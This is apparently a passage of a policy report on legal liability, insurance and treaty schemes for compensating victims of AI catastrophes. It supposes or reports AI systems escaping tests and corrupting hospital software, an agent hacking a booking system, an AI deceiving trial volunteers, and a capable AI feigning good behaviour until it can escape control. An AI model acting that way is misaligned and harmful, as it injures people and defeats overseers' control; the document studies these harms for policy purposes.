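The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. Material Tech's *Who's liable for AI harms* describes this as one of several moves by lawmakers to spare AI companies from liability.

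The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. The directive sets no cap on liability. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim from its importer or representative in the EU.

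However, only individuals can claim under the directive, not companies or hospitals. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, and it applies only if someone has supplied the product or put it into service. If a German patient dies because a commercial AI system chose the wrong dose, the directive helps the family a great deal. If the patient dies because an unreleased model escaped from a test in California and corrupted the hospital's software, the family would probably have to rely on ordinary German law and prove fault. The hospital's software might itself count as defective, but then its supplier would have to pay for harm caused by the developer's escaped model.

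### From one country's court to another's

All the families could sue the developer in its home state of California, but the judge could decline to hear foreign claims if a court elsewhere seemed more suitable. In 1986 a New York judge sent the Bhopal victims' claims against Union Carbide to India for this reason. The company settled there three years later for $470 million, far less than the Indian government had sought. Families in the hospital case would have a better argument for keeping their claims in California, because the test, the staff and the records would all be there.

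Victims can also sue at home, but the developer may own little in Kenya, so collecting would require an American court to enforce the Kenyan judgment. No treaty obliges American courts to do so. The United States signed a 2019 convention on enforcing foreign judgments but has not ratified it. Even among its members, the convention normally covers a judgment for injuries only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. When an AI system does its damage remotely, the parties could dispute whether that act happened on the developer's servers or in the hospital. Many American states, including California, do enforce foreign judgments under their own law if the foreign court had proper jurisdiction and the trial was fair.

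The outcome would also vary by country. European courts normally apply the law of the place where the damage occurs, so one escape could lead to trials under the laws of dozens of countries.

| Claimant | Most promising claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan family | Negligence, in California | Proving carelessness, and keeping the case there |
| German family | German fault law, or a product claim against the hospital's supplier | The developer never put the model on the market |
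| Brazilian pharmacy | Negligence, in California | It lost only income |
| Australian government, for deaths in Australia | State responsibility of the United States | Proving a breach, and finding a court |

The nuclear treaties solved most of these problems by naming one liable party and one court. No similar treaty exists for AI, and the developer's assets would still limit how much claimants could collect.

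### When is an AI system's conduct the state's own?

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company exercises governmental powers, follows the state's instructions or acts under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. State funding alone is not enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for all the abuses of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although it had financed, trained and armed them. A government grant or defence contract would therefore not by itself make the state responsible for harm caused by an AI laboratory's escaped model.

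Attribution is much easier when the state itself uses the AI system. A navy is part of the state, so the state could hardly argue that its navy's AI had acted alone. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* adds that a state may also be responsible before deployment, if it develops or buys a system without ensuring that the system complies with international law.

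A government that took over its leading AI laboratory to make it safer would therefore become directly responsible for what the laboratory's models did abroad, even though it would have answered only for failing to supervise the laboratory if it had left it alone.

### What due diligence would require

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. The qualifier is needed because governments disagree about whether due diligence online is a binding rule or, as a UN expert group put it in 2015, a voluntary norm. The International Law Commission's articles on prevention cover physical harm, so they would apply to the hospital deaths but might not apply to the theft of a database.

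If the duty applies, the prevention articles show roughly what it requires. A careful government would require approval for the most dangerous tests, inspect the containment and make developers report escapes quickly so that it could warn other countries. Luo (2026) suggests working through cloud companies, which can identify customers, keep records and cut off access, but does not claim that the companies themselves owe an international duty.

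Australia might base a claim over the Medicare break-in on the Corfu Channel case, which Albania lost because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. Australia would have to show that American officials knew about the breach, or that a careful government would have had a system for finding out. The second argument seems more promising, and every further incident strengthens it.

Australia would then have to prove causation. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) explains that this includes showing the harm was foreseeable enough to justify holding the state responsible. A developer's logs could make it far easier to trace harm to a particular model than to trace a flood to a country's emissions. But the claim against the state would be that it failed to regulate, so Australia would have to show that proper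 regulation would have prevented the escape. As with climate claims, there might also be no court able to hear the case.

### Does the right to life already require regulation?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They claim only that experts cannot rule out extinction, not that it is likely. They apply the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. Human rights treaties also require states to protect life, including from private companies. Together, these rules mean that a state must act before anyone has proved that the danger is real.

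The legal status of precaution is the weaker half of the argument. In a 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, which implies that it was not yet part of that law. The United States has long denied that precaution is legally binding.

The right to life offers a stronger basis. The UN committee that monitors the main civil rights treaty said in 2018 that states must address reasonably foreseeable threats to life. Since Druzin and colleagues wrote, it has become easier to call extinction from AI foreseeable. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, cites a senior safety researcher at Anthropic who put the chance of extinction within a decade at up to 10%.

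But China has never ratified that treaty. The United States has, but it insists that it owes nothing under the treaty to people outside its territory. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights likewise refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over climate change. This gap matters less for extinction, because an AI system that killed everyone would kill Americans too, and regulation that protected them would protect everyone else. It matters much more in the hospital example, where all the dead might be abroad.

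The duty is also vague, so a government could pass a weak reporting law and say it had regulated. After an extinction, nobody would be left to claim reparation. The argument does not establish who would pay victims. It is most useful for defining what due diligence should include, because it makes it harder for a state to plead that the science was uncertain.

### The argument about sovereignty

A state can also wrong another by violating its sovereignty, and governments disagree about when a computer intrusion does that. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes three positions. France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access by a state as a violation. Most Western states require damage, lost functionality or interference with government functions. Britain does not accept that a separate rule on sovereignty exists in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided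 taking a clear position.

If a state's own AI agent entered the Medicare portal without breaking anything, the African Union would consider that unlawful, but Britain probably would not. OpenAI is a private company, so even the strictest version of the rule would not by itself make the United States liable for what happened in June.

Kurosaki points out that the British and American positions protect their own spying but leave their AI companies exposed. If a foreign state copied a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the victim state might have no legal basis for countermeasures, because nothing would be damaged and the model would keep running. Such a theft also affects liability, because the thief could remove the model's safeguards and use it to harm a third country. That country's government would then have to decide whether to blame the thief, the developer or the state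 that failed to protect the model.

Tsvetelina van Benthem asks in *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) whether a state can violate another's sovereignty by accident, for example if its defensive AI attacks foreign computers without the operators' knowledge. The Commission's articles contain no general requirement of intent, so the answer depends on the particular rule. If states decide that the rule on sovereignty requires intent, they would find it easiest to escape responsibility when they use unpredictable systems.

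### No treaty on compensation

The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in 2024. The treaty requires members to provide effective remedies under national law for violations of human rights. It has no rule requiring one state to compensate another, and members are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. It largely exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights.

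The United Nations has created a Global Dialogue in which governments and others discuss how to govern AI, and a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI, but neither can award compensation.

### Washington turns to liability

The US government spent the autumn of 2026 promoting lawsuits as an alternative to regulation. This was a change of emphasis from March, when the White House recommended that American states not hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully (Tran, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, 2026).

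*Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September President Trump rejected calls to slow the AI industry down and pointed to the existing justice system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused AI companies of warning about extinction while asking for a "liability shield", and said they would not get one. He held OpenAI's management responsible for the July incident. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent also told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate".

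Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence. On 9 October, it told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify the penalty for not complying. In November, the Justice Department set up its own task force to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (Bonk 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*).

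Legal experts doubt that existing law can settle who is liable when an AI system does harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports few precedents on how careful developers must be, or on how to divide responsibility between a developer and the business that uses its model. Gabriel Weil, quoted by Stanciuc, warned that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet nobody would be liable under existing law. Two bills in Congress would fill part of this gap. One would require reasonable limits on models' hacking abilities, and the other would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care.

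Writing for LawAI, Weil concedes that existing tort law does not adequately deter very large harms, though he thinks reform could fix this. His doubts carry more weight than an opponent's would because he supports using liability to make AI safer.

The administration's position also leaves victims without a second source of money. When Congress first limited what reactor owners would owe for an accident, it committed public money to compensation. Bessent has refused to limit what AI companies owe, but he has also ruled out the government taking responsibility in their place. If the claims from the hospital disaster exceeded the developer's assets and insurance, the families would have nobody else to collect from.

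## Proposals to pool or tighten liability for AI catastrophes

The families in the hospital example need a claim they can win and someone with enough money to pay it. Strict liability would make claims easier to win, while compulsory insurance and industry pools would make more money available. Most proposals do one or the other, and nearly all are designed for a single country, usually the United States.

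### A model bill for strict liability

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that any American state could adopt. The bill would declare developing the most advanced AI models an abnormally dangerous activity, so judges would no longer have to decide whether strict liability applies.

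It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a figure each state could change, and whose models could do harm on a catastrophic scale. It defines that scale as any of the following:

- 100 deaths
- 500 serious injuries or illnesses
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The deaths, injuries or property damage can come from one event or add up over 12 months. The threshold is oddly abrupt. If 99 people die, their families have to rely on ordinary law, but a 100th death makes the developer strictly liable to all the families.

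Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own or contrary to its design. If one company trained a model and another modified it, victims could collect the whole sum from either. The bill would not make cloud providers, ordinary users or businesses that only use the model liable, though other laws still could. Without such rules, blame can be hard to divide. In an example from Axios, an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The model's maker, the business that built the agent, the cloud provider and the user could all share responsibility. Several American senators want both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

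The bill would help the families in the hospital example a great deal. They would not have to prove carelessness, and it would not matter that the developer had never sold the model. The bill applies if someone used the model from within a state that has adopted it, so Kenyan families could arguably rely on it if California adopted it and the test took place there. A court might still hesitate to apply a state law to deaths abroad.

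But the bill does not require insurance or create a fund, so the judgment-proof problem remains. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) adds that strict liability could hold back open-source AI and push AI companies to compete with their own customers. A developer that was liable for every hospital's use of its model might prefer to sell its own hospital software.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

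Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for catastrophes before they happen. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives people into taking a dangerous drug. Some of them fall ill and sue. Weil would make the developer pay for their injuries and also for the risk that such a system might have done something far worse. The extra payment would be punitive damages, which American courts can award on top of compensation.

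Weil gives the formula for one victim's share, *S*, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for courts to compensate. *CP* is the victim's loss, and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. *EP* measures how much precautions against the victim's injury would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and *EA* is the average of *EP* across all compensable injuries. A patient whom the system deceived would therefore get more than one who suffered the same loss from an ordinary software error.

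Suppose releasing a system creates a one-in-a-million chance of $100 trillion in harm, so the expected harm, *N*, is $100 million. Suppose the release also creates a 1% chance of a near miss that does $5 million in damage to one victim. The expected compensable harm is then $50,000, and *CP*/*CT* is $5 million divided by $50,000, or 100. With only one kind of injury, *EP* and *EA* are equal and cancel out. The award is $100 million × 100, or $10 billion. The company has a 1% chance of paying it, so its expected payment is $100 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

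Weil's explanation is inconsistent on one point, because he also suggests measuring *CT* by the harm the system actually did. That would make *CP*/*CT* equal to 1 and reduce the award to $100 million, so the company would expect to pay only $1 million. The larger award fits his aim of making developers pay for all the harm they expect to cause.

Current American law would not allow these punitive damages. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The proposed damages would be 2,000 times the compensation. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 interview, Weil said courts were unlikely to change the law themselves, but state legislatures could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness. Even then, the constitutional objection to the size of the damages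 might remain.

The scheme also works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil said in the same interview that insurance policies tended to have a maximum of around $10 billion. The table assumes that the risk of catastrophe stays the same and that the company could pay at most that much.

| Chance of a near miss | Near misses per catastrophe | Award needed | Expected payment if the company can pay only $10 billion |
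|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $100 billion | $10 million |
| 0.001% | 10 | $10 trillion | $100,000 |
| None | None | No award | Nothing |

In the third row, the company expects to pay a thousandth of the harm it risks. Weil accepts that his scheme fails when disasters come without warning, and that other policies would then be needed. The most dangerous systems could easily cause such disasters, since a capable AI that wanted to escape human control would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed.

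The formula is hard to apply to human extinction, even when near misses are common, because the damages are so large. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would amount to a loss of $80,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that loss has an expected cost of $80 billion. If a company that created this risk had a 1% chance of a near miss, it would have to pay $8 trillion after one.

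Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a developer could train its model never to lie to patients but leave it just as willing to seize control of a data centre. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and argues that the formula should give *EP* heavy weight. That helps if a court can estimate *EP*, but nobody has much experience of how preventing small failures affects the risk of large ones.

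Estimating *N* is hard too. Weil suggests testing the model to estimate, for each route to catastrophe, how likely the model is to be able to take it and how likely it is to do so. Juries would hear competing experts. He argues that their errors matter little as long as they are not biased in one direction. But if one expert puts the risk at one in a million and another at one in a billion, the award in the example is either $10 billion or $10 million.

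If courts can make such estimates, a regulator could arguably make them earlier and charge developers for the risk before release. Weil objects that a near miss reveals information nobody had beforehand, but his own formula uses the risk a reasonable developer would have estimated at release. A charge imposed then would be just as rough, but it would not depend on a small failure happening first.

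### Insurance that fewer companies want to sell

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model might do, and the developer could release the model only after finding an insurer willing to cover that amount.

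AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also by Weil, compares this with car insurance. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, and they want accurate ratings because they pay the claims. Safety auditors whom AI developers choose and pay have no such reason to be strict. An insurer might also restrain a developer whose managers believe the risk is negligible.

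But many insurers are moving away from AI. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that losses are mounting and some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks, while start-ups and specialists try to fill the gaps. By September, Allen (2026) had proposed government measures to develop the AI insurance market in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. In October, the AI developer Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company's insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

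If no insurer will sell the required cover, compulsory insurance becomes a ban. Weil might accept that for a model too dangerous to insure. But insurers also refuse risks simply because they lack data, so a fairly safe model could be banned too.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the US government could get better estimates by requiring insurers to calculate what they would lose in hypothetical severe AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. If every insurer estimated its losses from the same attack on a cloud provider, for instance, the government could see whether they were all exposed to the same failure. The exercise would not show how likely the attack was, but it could help determine how much cover to require.

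Catastrophe bonds, similar to the World Bank's pandemic bonds, could supply some of the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that they would also push developers towards stricter safety standards. Developers with poor safety records would presumably have to pay more interest. But the whole catastrophe bond market was worth roughly $60 billion in 2025, so it could cover only about 3% of a $2 trillion disaster even if investors put everything into AI risk.

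### Making rivals share the cost

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if an AI developer cannot pay all the damages it owes for a catastrophe, the rest of the industry should cover the remainder. Insurers in American states already have a similar arrangement for paying the policyholders of a bankrupt insurer.

Suppose a developer causes $500 billion in damage and can pay $100 billion. Four rivals must pay the other $400 billion, divided according to how risky each one is. If their shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they owe $160 billion, $120 billion, $80 billion and $40 billion.

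Friedman's main argument is that shared liability would give companies a reason to make one another safer. If a tool for detecting dangerous behaviour reduced the industry's expected unpaid damages by $1 billion a year, a company with a 10% share of its rivals' unpaid damages could save up to $100 million a year by giving the tool away. Without shared liability, it might gain nothing. Developers might also agree on common safety rules, and Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law to allow this.

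The plan is better designed than the American nuclear pool, in which a careless owner pays no more per reactor than a careful one. But Friedman would estimate risk from computing power, model size, revenue and similar figures, which measure how big a company is more than how careful it is. A large developer that spent heavily on safety could owe more than a small reckless one. Companies also guard their research, so rivals may not be able to see the dangers they would be paying for.

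Another worry is that developers will take more risks if others share the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before others contribute. However, he would consider an exception for a company close to a major safety breakthrough, and every developer would claim to be close to one.

The rivals might also be unable to pay. After an AI disaster, customers and investors could abandon all the large developers at once, just as those developers received bills for tens of billions of dollars. If one of the four went bankrupt, the other three would owe even more.

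A mutual insurer, like the clubs that tanker owners use, would organise the sharing of losses before a disaster. Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) propose one for the leading AI developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for research. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits settle without an expert investigation. They have a commercial interest in the subject, since all three have worked for a company that underwrites AI risk.

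*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, takes as its model the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged building in brick and spread knowledge of fire prevention. But a fire insurer has many members, and most of their houses do not burn in any one year, whereas an AI mutual might have five members, and a single disaster could ruin all of them. Such a mutual would probably be more useful for inspecting developers than for paying victims.

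### The government as last payer

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes combining private and public money in a scheme based partly on American nuclear law. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the most extreme risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* likewise says the worst risks may need a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support.

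Government support would help victims, but taxpayers would bear the losses of an industry whose profits go to shareholders. Charging developers a fee could reduce this subsidy. If the government promised $500 billion for a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, it could charge the industry the expected annual payout of $500 million. The fees collected would not cover an early disaster, but developers would pay something for the protection. If the true annual chance were 1 in 100, the fee would be a tenth of the expected payout.

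Capping the developers' own liability, as the nuclear law does for reactor owners, is harder to justify. Weil argues that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is compensation. Regulators know how to make reactors safe, so safety rules can replace some of the deterrence that a cap removes. Nobody yet knows how to write equivalent rules for the most advanced AI.

### Borrowing from vaccines, finance and nuclear power

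Most of these proposals leave out foreign victims or assume that they can sue in the developer's country. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's liability judgments. That would help a Kenyan family with a Kenyan judgment collect in California, but it would not increase the money available for compensation. Draft treaties on AI have mostly concerned limits on training and ways to verify compliance.

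Tran looks at what an international scheme could take from three existing ones.

| Scheme | What AI could borrow | Why it might not work |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for vaccine injuries | Payments without proof of fault, even in countries with weak courts | Vaccines were an urgent public need, while AI mainly earns private profits |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) support in financial crises | Quick, coordinated action by many governments | Governments often prefer to act alone when their security is at stake |
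| Nuclear treaties | One liable party and several layers of money | Many companies may have shaped an AI system, and some could not afford the liability |

The last difficulty is especially serious in poorer countries. A small company there might build a medical chatbot on an American model. If a treaty made only the company that deployed the chatbot liable, victims would have to sue a business with almost no assets. The model bill avoids this by making the original developers liable.

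Tran also warns that insurance minimums like those in the Paris Convention could shut out countries with small insurance markets. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and rivalry between the United States and China would make it harder for them to trust one another. The harms AI can cause range from one person's injury to a sudden attack on a power grid or a slow decline in the quality of public information, so Tran expects that several kinds of scheme will be needed. The paper does not propose a specific one.

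The IMF is the least convincing comparison for compensation, because it lends money that governments must repay. Tran also suggests that a slow government response to an AI incident may do less damage than a slow response to a pandemic. That is reasonable for a biased hiring program, but not for a model that is corrupting hospital software in 30 countries.

### A $2 trillion disaster

No government has proposed a treaty with several tiers of compensation for AI, so this example uses an invented one. In the example, AI agents built by one company damage power grids and payment systems, causing $2 trillion in losses across 60 countries. That is 16 times the $125 billion in damage that Friedman cites for Hurricane Katrina.

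Five companies build the most advanced models. Three of them, including the one responsible, are in a country called Northland, which suffers $300 billion of the losses. All 60 countries belong to a treaty with three tiers:

- The responsible developer pays up to $50 billion from its insurance and other assets.
- All five developers, including the responsible one, pay up to $30 billion each into an industry pool, for a total of $150 billion.
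- The member states contribute up to $200 billion. As in the Brussels nuclear convention, 35% of this depends on economic output, but the other 65% depends on AI computing power instead of reactor power.

Northland has 30% of the members' output and 60% of their AI computing power, so its share is 0.35 × 30% + 0.65 × 60% = 49.5%, or $99 billion.

If Northland never joined, courts elsewhere could seize only the $5 billion that the responsible company owns abroad. The pool would lose three of its five companies, and Northland's victims could not claim from it. The other 59 countries could still compensate their own people for disasters that start in Northland, or exclude those disasters to avoid paying for a country that contributes nothing.

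| | Northland joins | Northland stays out, but the treaty covers its companies' disasters | Northland stays out, and the treaty excludes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible developer | $50 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Industry pool | $150 billion | $60 billion | Nothing |
| Member states | $200 billion | $101 billion | Nothing |
| Total paid | $400 billion | $166 billion | $5 billion |
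| Members' losses | $2 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Paid per dollar lost | 20 cents | 10 cents | 0.3 cents |

Even if every country joined, the treaty would leave $1.6 trillion unpaid. Its public tier would still be nearly 600 times as large as the €300 million that members of the Brussels convention share, an arrangement that took almost 18 years to bring into force.

Removing the cap on the responsible developer's liability would help victims, but less than the company's value before the disaster might suggest. Suppose the company had been worth $800 billion and was worth $200 billion afterwards. With the cap, it would pay $80 billion, including its share of the pool. Without the cap, it could lose the full $200 billion, and victims would get 26 cents on the dollar instead of 20.

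Northland has a strong reason to stay out. As a member, its treasury and companies would pay $239 billion for this disaster, while its victims would receive $60 billion. If a foreign company had caused the disaster, Northland and its companies would still pay $189 billion, which is more than its victims would receive unless their losses approached $1 trillion. In return, its companies would get a limit on what they owed and a single set of rules. These benefits are useful, but they would have to be worth a great deal to justify payments this large.

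The other countries could pressure Northland by copying the rule that makes tanker owners carry insurance to enter members' ports. They could let a developer sell its models in their markets only if it belonged to the pool and held $50 billion of cover for all its operations. If Northland's three companies complied, the treaty could pay $301 billion, or about 18 cents per dollar, without Northland's government.

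The members would need to secure that money in advance, for example through deposits or bank guarantees. Otherwise the companies could leave those markets after a disaster instead of paying. The rule would also have little effect on a developer that did not sell abroad, such as a military laboratory.

### Innovation, open models and rival governments

AI companies might respond to any of these schemes by releasing fewer useful products. Weil replies that liability would slow a developer substantially only when the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when it should slow down. This is mostly right if the developer can charge for the benefits it creates. But suppose a model would earn its developer $10 billion, give users another $50 billion in benefits they didn't pay for, and cause $20 billion in expected harm. Society would gain $40 billion, but a fully liable developer would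 lose $10 billion. Subsidizing unusually beneficial models would be better than letting every developer ignore the harm.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to fit into a compensation scheme. The model bill would make their developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those caused by modified versions. Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that giving software away should not excuse a developer from taking care, any more than charitable work excuses a hospital. That is a good argument against immunity, but victims would still collect nothing from a developer that is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach.

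An industry pool could pay in such cases, as the oil fund pays for spills from ships that nobody can identify. The companies in the pool would then pay for competitors that contributed nothing to it. They would probably demand restrictions on open models in return, which could protect their own profits as much as the public.

Rivalry between the United States and China is a serious obstacle to a treaty, but it would not necessarily prevent one. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the satellite liability treaty during the Cold War, though on much easier terms. A treaty that could cost one government $99 billion for a single AI disaster would be much harder to agree on. Both countries may also fear that the cost of insurance would slow their companies while the other's moved ahead. They could reduce that fear by imposing the same charges at the same time, but each would need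 a way to check that the other was collecting them.

If an AI catastrophe shut down banks and courts, victims would need food, medicine and working equipment more than claims for money. The only payments that could still help would be those made beforehand, such as insurance premiums, fees for government support and punitive damages after near misses. Governments could spend some of that money on emergency supplies and backup systems, so that help would not depend on anyone winning a lawsuit.
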